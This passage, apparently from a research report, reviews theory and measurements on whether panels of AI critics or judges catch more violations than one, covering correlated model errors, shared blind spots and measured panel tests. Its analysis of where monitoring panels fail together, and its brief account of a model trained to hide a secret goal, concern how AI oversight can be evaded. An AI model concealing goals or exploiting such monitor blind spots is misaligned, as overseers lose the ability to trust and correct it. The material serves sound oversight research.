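This answers the claim that careless programming alone produced the result. It doesn't show how strong the dependence would be elsewhere, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied. In *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of the field, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) found clear evidence that diverse programs improve reliability somewhat, but no agreement on how much. The question has become practical again because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, and people are experimenting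 with doing so (The Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026).

### Critics with opposite weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to programs, or critics, drawn from a single population. Littlewood and Miller (1989) considered what happens when the developers deliberately use different methods, so that what is hard for one is not necessarily hard for the other. For two critics A and B, let θ_A and θ_B be their chances of missing a particular violation. Averaged over all violations, the chance that both miss is

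E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the critics tend to find the same violations hard. It can be negative if the violations that are hard for A are easy for B, and the pair then catches more violations than it would if their misses were independent. Littlewood generalised Hughes's hardware model and showed that deliberately different components can, in theory, also do better than independent ones.

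The example with easy and hard violations shows how large the difference can be. Split the violations into two equal classes and compare three pairs of critics, each of which has an average detection rate of 50%:

| Pair of critics | Both miss, class 1 | Both miss, class 2 | Detected overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both catch 90% of class 1 and 10% of class 2 | 1% | 81% | 59% |
| Both catch 50% of each class | 25% | 25% | 75% |
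| One catches 90% and 10%, the other 10% and 90% | 9% | 9% | 91% |

A developer who knows only the average detection rates can't tell the six critics in the table apart. The gain in the last row comes from having, for each class of violation, a critic that is good at catching it.

As the panel grows, the balance between the two kinds of critic matters. With four critics from the last row, two of each kind catch 99.2% of violations, three of one kind and one of the other catch 96.3%, and four of the same kind catch 67.2%. Littlewood and Miller derived the best way to divide effort among methods for certain systems that work as long as one of *n* programs does. This condition corresponds to the union rule. They found no comparably simple rule for a two-out-of-three vote.

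Making critics different doesn't guarantee a negative covariance. Salako and Strigini note that two development processes will always differ somewhat, and that this alone is no reason to expect an especially low rate of joint failure. The differences have to affect which cases each critic gets wrong.

### Checking and testing railway software

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies this theory to people looking for faults in one program, which is much closer to peer critique. Littlewood and colleagues prove that applying the same fault-finding method twice can never do better than it would if the two applications detected faults independently. Combining two different methods can do better if the covariance of their difficulties is negative.

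However, mixing methods can be worthwhile even without a negative covariance. Suppose two uses of method A leave as many faults as two uses of method B. Then one use of each leaves fewer, unless each fault is exactly as hard to detect with A as with B. This holds even if the covariance is positive, because two uses of the same method overlap even more in the faults they miss.

The researchers illustrated the theory with data from an earlier experiment on railway signalling. The experimenters had recruited 88 computer science students, trained half of them to check code by reading it and half to test it by running it, and planted eight faults in each of two programs. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained. The two groups tended to miss different faults. In program 2, for example, 15% of the checkers and 94% of the testers missed one fault, while 81% of the checkers and 28% of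 the testers missed another.

From these miss rates, Littlewood and colleagues calculated the share of faults that a pair of people would leave undetected:

| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One checker and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The mixed pair is best for both programs. It does better than independence would predict in program 2, where the covariance is negative, and slightly worse in program 1, where the covariance is slightly positive. The students didn't work in pairs, so these figures are calculated from individual results, and eight faults per program is a small sample. The mixed pair's advantage over two checkers is four to seven percentage points, much smaller than the gap between 59% and 91% in the invented example.

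The best combination also depends on which faults are common. Four of the 16 faults involved the routes that trains take over track sections. Checkers missed these 70% of the time and testers 29%. On the other 12 faults, checkers missed 33% and testers 55%.

Littlewood and colleagues then considered a new program in which half of the faults involve train routes. From class averages alone, they calculated that two testers would miss 19.2% of the faults and a mixed pair 19.4%, despite a negative covariance. But class averages treat all faults in a class as equally hard to find, which makes repeating a method look better than it is. With the miss rates for individual faults, two testers would miss about 23% and the mixed pair still about 19%. Ignoring differences within a class can therefore change which pair looks better.

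The number of violations caught may not be the right measure, because a method can find many trivial faults and miss a serious one. The same mathematics works if each fault counts in proportion to how often it makes the program fail, but two methods that find faults equally well may then improve reliability by different amounts.

### Correlations between pairs are not enough

With two critics, the detection rates and ρ fix the result exactly. With three, even knowing the correlation between every pair doesn't. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of violation, and compare two panels of critics A, B and C:

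| Kind of violation | Caught in panel 1 by | Caught in panel 2 by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A only |
| 3 | A and C | B only |
| 4 | B and C | C only |

In both panels, each critic catches two of the four kinds of violation, so *p* = 0.5. Any two critics both catch exactly one kind and both miss one, as independence requires, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet panel 1 catches 75% of violations and panel 2 catches all of them, while three fully independent critics would catch 87.5%.

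Real critics are unlikely to follow either pattern exactly, but the problem remains in less extreme cases. For the critics that catch 90% of easy violations and 10% of hard ones, the correlation between any two is 0.64. A second population has the same *p* and ρ if every critic always catches the same 32% of violations, never catches another 32%, and has an independent 50% chance of catching each of the remaining 36%. Two critics from either population catch 59% of violations. Twenty critics catch 94% in the first population and 68% in the second, where adding more critics can't raise the total above 68%.

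Eckhardt and Lee had a similar objection to an earlier model of redundant software, which calculated the chance that more than two versions fail together from the chance that two do. They doubted that one correlation coefficient could represent a chance of joint failure that varies from input to input, and used the whole distribution of difficulty across inputs instead.

### Why the effective number doesn't fit the union formula

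A tempting shortcut is to convert *n* correlated critics into a smaller number of independent ones. The usual formula for the effective number of critics is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

The effective number of critics comes from the variance of an average. If *n* scores each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. An average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent scores would have the same variance, so that is the effective number. The conversion is exact for calculating how much an average fluctuates, for example when a developer averages several critics' ratings.

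The union rule's detection rate depends on how often all the critics miss the same violation, and the variance of an average doesn't determine that. Using the effective number of critics as *n* in 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ can therefore give a detection rate that is too low or too high.

For the five critics that find half of the violations easy and half hard, the effective number of independent critics is 1.4. Using that number in the union formula gives a detection rate of 62%, but the five critics together catch 70.5%.

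An error in the other direction is more dangerous. Suppose ten critics each catch 90% of violations, share a blind spot covering 5% of violations, and are otherwise independent. Their correlation is about 0.47, which makes their effective number 1.9, and the union formula then gives a combined detection rate of 98.7%. The real rate is 95%, so the critics miss about four times as many violations as the calculation suggests. Adding critics would barely help, because almost everything the ten miss is in the blind spot.

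### Repeated checks of one answer

Variation in difficulty also affects systems like Watts and Sokol's, which replace an answer that fails its checks. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, analyse the version in which all *t* checks must approve. Let ε be the share of generated answers that are wrong. If the checks are conditionally independent, and have the same detection rate *p* and false-alarm rate *f* for every answer, the odds that an accepted answer is wrong are

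[ε / (1 − ε)] × [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *f*)]ᵗ.

As long as *p* is greater than *f*, these odds shrink by the same factor with each check. But Zhao and colleagues also prove a more general result, in which some answers are easier to approve than others. Let *V* be the chance that a check approves a particular wrong answer, and *W* the chance that it approves a particular right one. The odds become

ε E[*V*ᵗ] / ((1 − ε) E[*W*ᵗ]),

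and they need not fall geometrically.

They can even rise. Suppose 10% of generated answers are wrong, and each check has an average detection rate of 50% and rejects 5% of right answers. The table applies the formula to three kinds of wrong answers and shows the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

| Checks | All equally hard to catch | Half caught 90% of the time, half 10% | 20% never caught, the rest 62.5% of the time |
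|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| 20 | under 0.0001% | 1.8% | 5.8% |

In the last column, the share of errors among accepted answers is higher with twenty checks than with one, even though the extra checks don't let more wrong answers through. Each added check rejects some right answers, while the wrong answers in the blind spot always pass, so they make up a growing share of what the system accepts.

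Watts and Sokol's password test is a practical example, since some leaks were much harder to catch than others. Zhao and colleagues found variation in the answers themselves. When they had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carry out chains of calculations, its error rate differed so sharply between points in a chain that a single rate did not describe the data.

Their analysis also suggests that a developer can avoid assuming independence by treating the *t* checks as one procedure and measuring the rates at which it approves right answers and wrong answers. These two rates, together with ε, give the share of accepted answers that are wrong, however strongly the checks depend on each other. The test must include enough wrong answers to reveal the rare ones that every check approves, and the result holds only for the number of checks tested.

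## How often do AI models make the same mistakes?

Large tests have repeatedly found that AI models fail on the same questions more often than they would if they erred independently. The size of the difference is harder to determine because researchers measure shared error in several ways. Most of these tests also ask models to answer questions rather than look for violations in someone else's work.

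### Measures of shared error

The simplest measure takes the questions that two models both got wrong and counts how often they gave the same wrong answer. It shows whether their mistakes follow a common pattern, but not how many questions they both get wrong, which determines how many violations two critics would both miss. The measure is useless for yes-or-no verdicts because each question has only one wrong answer. Two critics that both miss a forbidden refund promise, for example, must both have passed it, so their agreement is always 100%.

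The error correlation ρ and the two models' error rates together determine how often both models are wrong, but ρ doesn't depend on which wrong answers they gave. For the union rule, researchers have to calculate ρ on violations alone, because on a mix of good and bad outputs it also reflects shared false alarms.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. It starts from *c*_obs, the chance that two models pick the same option on a question, given the probabilities they assign to each option. It then corrects for *c*_exp, the agreement expected from two independent models that are equally accurate and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options:

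CAPA = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

If every question has *k* options and the models assign the correct option average probabilities of *a*₁ and *a*₂, then *c*_exp = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*k* − 1). A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than they would if they were independent.

The three measures can rank the same models differently. Suppose three pairs of models answer 100 questions with four options each, and every model is wrong on 40 of them (the numbers are invented):

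| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions both get wrong | 25 | 16 | 40 |
| Same wrong answer | 15 | 16 | 0 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Error correlation | 0.38 | 0 | 1 |
| CAPA | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

When both models in pair 2 err, they always give the same wrong answer, but they err together only as often as independence predicts. Pairs 1 and 3 have the same CAPA, but both models err on 40 questions in pair 3 and on 25 in pair 1. CAPA combines shared right answers with identical wrong ones, so it doesn't determine the number of joint errors when questions have more than two options. For yes-or-no verdicts, that number can be calculated from CAPA and the two models' error rates.

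### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how often models agree on wrong answers, covering over 350 models. Most of its data come from two public leaderboards that record how models answered thousands of multiple-choice questions.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
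|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer more often than chance would predict in 97.5% of pairs on Helm and all pairs on Hugging Face. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

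The random level is a low bar because it assumes all wrong options are equally tempting. If a question has one attractive wrong answer, two models with nothing else in common may both choose it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares a pair's agreement on each question with a baseline drawn from the other models. Tempting options seem to matter a lot. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

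### More accurate models err more alike

Kim and colleagues used a regression to find which pairs of models agree most when both are wrong. Agreement was higher for pairs that shared a developer or a base architecture, and for more accurate models. They estimate that, on Helm, two models from different companies agree on about 52% of their joint errors if each is one standard deviation less accurate than average, and about 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate.

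Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy. They then compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group, so that copies and closely related models would not inflate the result. On both tests, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

Better models can have more strongly correlated errors and still fail together on fewer questions. Suppose two models each err on 40% of questions, with an error correlation of ρ = 0.3, and two better models each err on 10%, with ρ = 0.6. Both models are wrong on 23% of questions in the weaker pair and 6% in the better pair. But in the weaker pair, each model is right on 42% of the questions the other gets wrong, compared with 36% in the better pair. As models improve, a second critic may therefore catch a smaller share of what the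 first one misses, even though they miss fewer violations together.

Shared mistakes also affect how a model judges another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, against 41% for the small Qwen model). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. After adjusting for the judged model's accuracy, the correlation between marks and similarity was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

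Kim and colleagues saw a similar effect when they used one model's answers as the answer key for others. A wrong answer then counts as correct whenever the judge made the same mistake, so each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven makers. Developers use panels of this kind to grade AI outputs. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled every pair, and Kohli took their most common label as the right answer.

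The nine judges were each wrong on 28% to 36% of the items. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39 (range 0.16 to 0.60). At that average, the usual formula makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. A majority vote of the panel was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%.

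The best judge also beat the panel on two similar datasets, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, and on a test of choosing the better of two answers, by 2.8 points. Rewording the prompt, reordering the labels and adding randomness to the judges' output barely changed the effective number of judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. Dropping a judge improved the panel in six of nine cases.

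People seem to share mistakes less often than AI models do. Kohli estimates that ten randomly chosen people who labelled the sentences would be equivalent to 5.8 independent votes.

These results concern majority votes. For the union argument, the important figure is how often all nine judges were wrong, which was 51 items, or 5.1%. Multiplying their error rates gives about one item in 25,000. At least one judge was therefore right on 94.9% of the items, while the best judge alone was right on 71.8%. (The effective number is a poor guide here: 2.18 independent votes would all be wrong on 8.6% of items.)

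### Telling the right dissent from the wrong ones

The 94.9% is weak support for adding critics, because nine judges picking at random among three labels would include at least one right answer 97.4% of the time. A right answer somewhere on the panel is of little use unless someone can tell which one it is.

On 229 of the 1,000 items, at least one judge on Kohli's panel chose the right label, but it lost the vote. More elaborate ways of combining the votes barely helped, even when Kohli used the right answers to set each judge's weight. Disagreement among the judges can still show a person which items to check. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of those. If a person correctly settled every split decision, only those 29 errors would remain, but the person would have to read the other 681 items.

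Other panels have the same problem. On the Colombian law questions, at least one of 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, but their majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, below the best single model's 90.5%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested four ways of predicting which of 15 models to trust on each question, and none reliably beat using the best model for every question. In one, GPT-5-mini read a summary of every model's strengths before choosing, and it picked the same model every time.

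Under the union rule, nobody has to choose between critics who disagree, since a single flag is enough. That works well if someone can check the flag. When critic A quotes the sentence promising a refund, an employee needs only seconds to compare it with the delivery date, whatever B and C reported. If nobody can check, the shop has to hold back every reply that any critic wrongly flags.

### Are the questions just hard?

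Models might fail together because some questions are harder than others. Kohli tested this by using disagreement among the hundred people as a measure of difficulty. He sorted the items into three levels of difficulty and shuffled each judge's errors within each level. This kept the effect of measured difficulty and removed any other link between the judges. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. In a separate simulation, difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, or 13.5% with ten levels instead of three.

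However, disagreement among people doesn't necessarily show how hard a sentence is for a language model. Models may all be wrong about a sentence that nearly everyone reads the same way, and this test would count the shared mistake as correlation beyond difficulty.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) instead estimated difficulty from the models' own answers. They reanalysed data from the two leaderboards with a standard statistical model from educational testing, which gives each test-taker an ability and each item a difficulty. Once they allowed difficulty to vary, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

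Jo and colleagues warn against concluding that the models are independent. If all the models in a sample share a weakness, the questions that expose it will look hard, and the analysis will attribute the models' joint failures to difficulty. When they ran the analysis on OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed nearly uncorrelated. As they added models from other companies, the correlation between the OpenAI models reappeared. They also prove that a statistical model with enough hidden properties for each question can make any pattern of joint errors look independent.

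The dispute over why models make the same mistakes matters for deciding what to do next. If models share a weakness because they had similar training, a different kind of critic might not have it, but changing critics will help much less if the violations are hard for any critic. The dispute doesn't matter for predicting what the union rule will catch, because a violation that every critic misses does the same harm whatever the reason.

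### Wrong answer keys

Several good models will also appear to fail together if the answer key is wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models got wrong on MMLU-Pro, a test of over 12,000 questions. At least 36 models chose the same wrong answer on seven of them, and six of those seven questions had either a wrong key or more than one right option.

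Near-unanimous errors are therefore a good reason to check the answer key, but bad keys don't seem to explain most shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied models making rough numerical estimates. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in its key as possibly wrong, and removing those items changed the average error that models shared on an item by only 5.3%. In Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, the error correlation was 0.28 on a dataset with almost no labelling mistakes and 0.24 on the one with the most.

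Some of the joint errors Kohli reports are also doubtful. For 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, fewer than half of the hundred people had chosen the label counted as correct. Even without those 22, 29 items remain, compared with the 0.04 expected if the judges erred independently.

### Agreement as a sign of correctness

If models share mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined this using data from 53 people on a graduate course, who had asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models each question 50 times. The questions came from a maths competition and GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. On 77% of the GPQA results, at least 80% of the full GPT-4.1's answers agreed. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 36% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, which was about equally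 accurate overall.

That part of the audit measures how far a model agrees with itself. In a smaller, exploratory check, Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. The chance level takes account of which options each model tends to choose when it is wrong:

| Claude model | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
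| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

With so few questions, the result for Opus could be chance. All four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions. At least one of those six may be marked incorrectly, since every model chose D and the answer key lists B. The models tended to be confident in their shared mistakes, giving the same wrong answer in most of their runs. So a developer can't safely assume that an output has no violations just because critics from two companies both confidently approve it.

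### When models approve or reject

The task in Li and Hai (2026), *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, is closer to a critic's decision about whether to flag an output. They had 28 models approve or reject items in four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking maths solutions, reviewing code and spotting popular misconceptions. Unlike most researchers, they measured the correlation between models' errors separately for bad items and good ones. Among openly available models from different families, it averaged about 0.60 on bad items and 0.58 on good ones. Repeated runs of the same model were almost perfectly correlated.

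Li and Hai's 0.60 isn't directly comparable with Kohli's 0.39. Li and Hai assume that each verdict comes from an underlying continuous score, and they estimate the correlation between those scores, which is higher than the correlation between the verdicts. In Chen's maths data, the correlation is 0.78 for the scores and 0.53 for the verdicts. On Li and Hai's assumptions, two critics that each catch 80% of bad items would both miss about 10% of them, instead of the 4% that independence predicts. Their average leaves out models that approved or rejected nearly everything, because the method doesn't work for them.

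Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 open-weight models whether claims were true and measured how often two models both accepted a false claim. These joint misses occurred on 30.2% of false claims, or 13.3% after correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes too readily. Independent errors would have produced 9.3% after the same correction, so correlation added about four percentage points, and the models' individual error rates accounted for most of the joint misses. For weak critics like these, becoming more accurate may reduce joint misses more than becoming more independent.

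*Taxi* (2026) found a larger excess of shared errors in computer security. Four AI agents investigated 2,737 warnings from a program that scans code for vulnerabilities and decided which were real. All four were wrong on 574 warnings, compared with about 120 expected if their errors were independent. Nearly half of the 574 came from one software project, but without it the count was still 309, compared with an expected 65. The shared errors include both false alarms that the agents believed and real vulnerabilities that they dismissed, but only the dismissed vulnerabilities would be misses under the union rule.

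No published study seems to report the error correlation, on violations alone, between critics enforcing a written policy. The nearest, *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), reports only how often pairs of safety judges agree, which ranged from 63% to 88%. When the researchers reworded the policy, each judge changed some verdicts, but on almost entirely different items from the other judges. Mistakes caused by a policy's wording may therefore be less widely shared than others, which is some reason to use several critics.

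No one seems to have measured shared errors among the models released since the summer of 2026. The newest large group of models to be tested is in Chen's study from June, which covers 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. The rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models is only 2.3%, and such predictions underestimate joint failures by a larger factor as the number of models grows. On a set of 63 difficult programming problems, 18 models all failed on the same five.

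The format of the task made a large difference to how often all the models failed on the same question. Chen gave models 79 GPQA questions in two forms. With multiple-choice options, at least one model got each question right. When the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed on ten questions. Some of the success with options was probably luck, as in the example of random guessing. A critic that has to find and explain a violation can't rely on that kind of luck, so tests that require only a verdict may make joint misses look rarer than they are.

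## How much more do several AI critics catch in measured tests?

Researchers have tested panels by giving several critics the same faulty outputs and counting the faults that at least one of them flags. This measures what a panel catches more directly than correlations between models' errors do. In these tests, extra critics caught more faults, but far fewer than independent critics would have.

### One model reading eight times

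Dong ran the most detailed of these tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python programs for two standard benchmarks, and Dong kept the 110 that passed the visible tests, which Haiku had seen, but failed a larger hidden set. The critic, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, saw the specification, the visible tests and the program. Dong counted a reading as a flag if the critic reported at least one fault serious enough to block the program. Since every program had passed the visible tests, these faults are harder to spot than most.

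A single reading flagged 10.7% of the faulty programs on average. Eight readings, combined under the union rule, flagged 30.0% (95% interval 20.0% to 40.7%), along with 16.0% of 150 correct programs. If the misses had been independent, eight readings would have flagged

1 − (1 − 0.107)⁸ = 59.6%

of the faulty ones. The seven extra readings therefore added 19 percentage points instead of 49.

The shortfall arises because the flags were spread unevenly across programs. Dong's rates imply 94 flags on faulty programs over the eight readings. Terra flagged 17 programs exactly once, flagged another 16 in nearly five of the eight readings on average, and never flagged the remaining 77. If every program had had the same 10.7% chance of being flagged in each reading, only about 44 would never have been flagged, and almost none would have been flagged five times.

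The eighth reading still added 1.9 points, compared with the 4.8 it would have added if the readings had been independent. Dong had decided in advance to call the curve flat only if the last reading added less than one point. By that standard it had not flattened, so the data don't show where detection would level off.

Some of these flags may have marked a faulty program without identifying the real failure. Dong kept the full text of one reading, in which Terra flagged nine of the faulty programs. Two AI raters checked whether Terra had described the real failure in each. It had done so for five to seven of the nine, depending on how the ratings are combined.

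### Twenty readings by three models

Dong then pooled Terra's eight readings with eight by Haiku, the model that wrote the programs, and four by GPT-6 Astra set to high reasoning. Together the twenty readings flagged 53 of the 110 faulty programs, or 48.2%. Terra's readings alone flagged 30.0%, Haiku's 17.3% and Astra's 32.7%. Three independent critics with those rates would have flagged 61%.

Twenty also overstates the number of distinct readings. Haiku ran at the setting that minimises randomness, so it gave nearly the same verdicts each time, and its last seven readings added only 1.8 points. Dong suggests treating the pool as roughly thirteen readings.

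The pool also flagged 36.0% of the correct programs. Among the programs that Terra had passed all eight times, Haiku and Astra flagged 20 of the 77 faulty ones (26%) and 30 of the 126 correct ones (24%), so a flag from either model was hardly any evidence of a fault in these programs. Some programs counted as correct may have faults that the hidden tests don't reach, but twelve more readings still brought little benefit.

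### The 57 programs that nobody flagged

All twenty readings missed the other 57 faulty programs. More readings might still catch some of them, because a program that each reading has a 5% chance of flagging would go unflagged in twenty independent readings 36% of the time. When Dong extended the pool to forty readings by six kinds of critic, one of them Terra with an extra instruction, the number of programs that no reading had flagged fell from 57 to 32.

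Two AI raters judged that the specification left the disputed behaviour open in 44 of the 57. That judgement depends on how the question is asked. An earlier classification started with whether the visible tests covered the failing case, and it attributed 46 of the 57 to untested edge cases. A third model, which was not one of the three critics, later judged that the specification left the answer open for 38 of the 57. But it was an unreliable rater, giving the same judgement both times on only seven of the 11 programs it saw twice. An open specification doesn't make a miss certain. Of the 68 programs that the first two raters put in the open-specification group, 43 were flagged in at least one of the forty readings.

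Dong also changed the specifications for 32 of the 44 programs by giving a model the inputs on which each program failed and having it add one rule to cover them. A critic then read each program four times with the new specification. It correctly described the fault in nine programs, but in none with the original specification or when filler of the same length replaced the rule. For the other 23 programs, where the critic never described the fault, the new rule contradicted the hidden tests entirely. The rule also partly contradicted the tests for two of the nine.

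The nine successes come from only five programming problems, so the result is statistically weak (p = 0.06). But it suggests that some shared misses could be fixed more easily by writing down the rule the critics are supposed to enforce than by adding another critic.

### Eight models looking for security flaws

Even much stronger critics miss some of the same flaws. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 265 real code changes that had introduced security flaws into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Eight models reviewed each change with access to the surrounding code. An AI judge counted a flaw as caught only if the model explained its cause, so flagging the right line for the wrong reason didn't count.

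The best model, Grok 4.6, found 78.1% of the flaws. The table adds the other models in order of strength and compares the flaws they all missed with the number expected from their separate miss rates:

| Models pooled | Flaws missed by all | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 58 | 58 |
| + GPT-6 Sol and GLM 5.3 | 27 | 3.5 |
| + Claude Opus 5.5 | 24 | 0.9 |
| + four weaker models | 23 | 0.05 |

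Adding two more strong critics cut Grok's misses by more than half, which is worthwhile when each miss is a security hole. The next five models together found only four more flaws, as would be expected if the models tend to miss the same ones.

The weaker models added so little because they mostly found the easy flaws. Each of the top four models found about half of the flaws that only one to three other models found, while each of the four weaker models found less than a fifth of such flaws.

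In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw, but the judge rejected its explanation because it described a different problem. In one change to the data-transfer program curl, for example, a pointer could refer to memory that the program had already freed. All eight models commented on the file, but four called the problem a memory leak and the three GPT models called it a logic error.

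No model explained 23 of the flaws, but at least four models reported something about nearly all of them. Holding back every change that drew a report would therefore have stopped nearly all 23, along with most of the repaired versions of the same changes. Yang and colleagues add that some of the 23 may reflect overly strict criteria or mistakes by the judge, which would count against every model.

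### A second reading or a second model

In Song's test on the 150 planted errors described earlier, two reviews by different models caught more than two by the same model. A fresh session of Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had written the material, found 56 errors, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85 (56.7%), fewer than the roughly 96 expected if their detections had been independent. Two Claude sessions together found 64 (42.7%).

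Those figures come from the most favourable runs. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors and Claude pairs between 30.0% and 42.7%. The scoring may also have favoured the mixed pair, because the scoring program compared the reviewers' words with Korean descriptions of the errors, and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English. Song had no raw output to check Claude's records against.

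Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, reported that adding a second model made code review worse. They tested five models on 150 code changes and measured a detection rate of 29.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 alone. When they kept every finding from either Haiku or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 22.6%, and it was lower still with each of the other three partners. The rate couldn't have fallen if the runs and the scoring were the same, because a union includes everything Haiku found. Precision also rose from 49% to at least 63%, which doesn't fit their explanation that the second model mainly contributed false alarms.

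The most likely cause is a difference in scoring. In the paper's breakdown by programming language, Haiku has 61 correct findings instead of the 92 in the main comparison, which implies a detection rate of about 17% and a precision of 68%. Against that baseline, adding Sonnet raised detection to 23% and lowered precision to 63%, the usual effect of combining two models' findings. This comparison is reconstructed from the published totals, so it doesn't prove that the second model helped, but the paper gives no good reason to believe that it hurt.

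More detections don't necessarily lead to better work. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), a model wrote code and revised it once after a review. It solved 77% of the problems in a programming benchmark after one reviewer's comments and 75% after the combined comments of two independent reviewers, a difference within the noise. These scores measure how well the model repaired its code rather than how many faults the reviewers caught. The second reviewer may have found real faults that the model failed to fix, or raised false ones that led it to break working code.

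### When another model merges the findings

Several systems give all the critics' reports to another model, which writes a single report, instead of applying the union rule directly. In *SWR-Bench*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,000 proposed code changes from popular Python projects. Human reviewers had asked for improvements in half of them, and the test was whether an AI reviewer would raise the same points.

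One review by Gemini 2.5 Flash found 13.9% of the points. When the same model reviewed each change ten times and then merged its ten reports, it found 30.4%. Precision stayed at about 17%, since the merging step can drop false alarms as well as combine real findings. If the ten reviews had been independent, their union would have found 78%. The merging step may also have dropped correct findings, so the gap can't be attributed to shared misses alone.

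Zeng and colleagues also found that only 27 of the test's roughly 950 points turned up in all five review runs of one model, which they read as a sign of unstable detection. It is also a sign that some points are much easier to find than others. If every point were equally easy to find, even the model with the highest detection rate in the study, 36%, would be expected to find fewer than six of them in all five runs.

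In 2025 Anthropic used a similar arrangement to investigate a whole model instead of a single output. Its researchers had trained a model to pursue a goal and keep it secret. An AI agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and inspect its internal workings identified the goal in 13% of attempts. Agents often stuck with an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

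Anthropic says only that it used "many" agents in its announcement. Four independent attempts at 13% each would give a 43% chance of at least one success, and ten would give 75%. The formula should be accurate for the separate attempts here because they all started from the same state and looked for the same hidden goal, so their misses couldn't be correlated through some violations being harder than others. If there were more than four agents, the shortfall probably arose when the outer agent had to pick out the right answer from among the wrong ones. Anthropic had also used this test while developing the agents, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

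### One stronger critic instead

The money for several critics could go towards a better one. Dong's results allow a rough comparison on the same programs:

| Critic | Readings | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4 | 21% | 11% |
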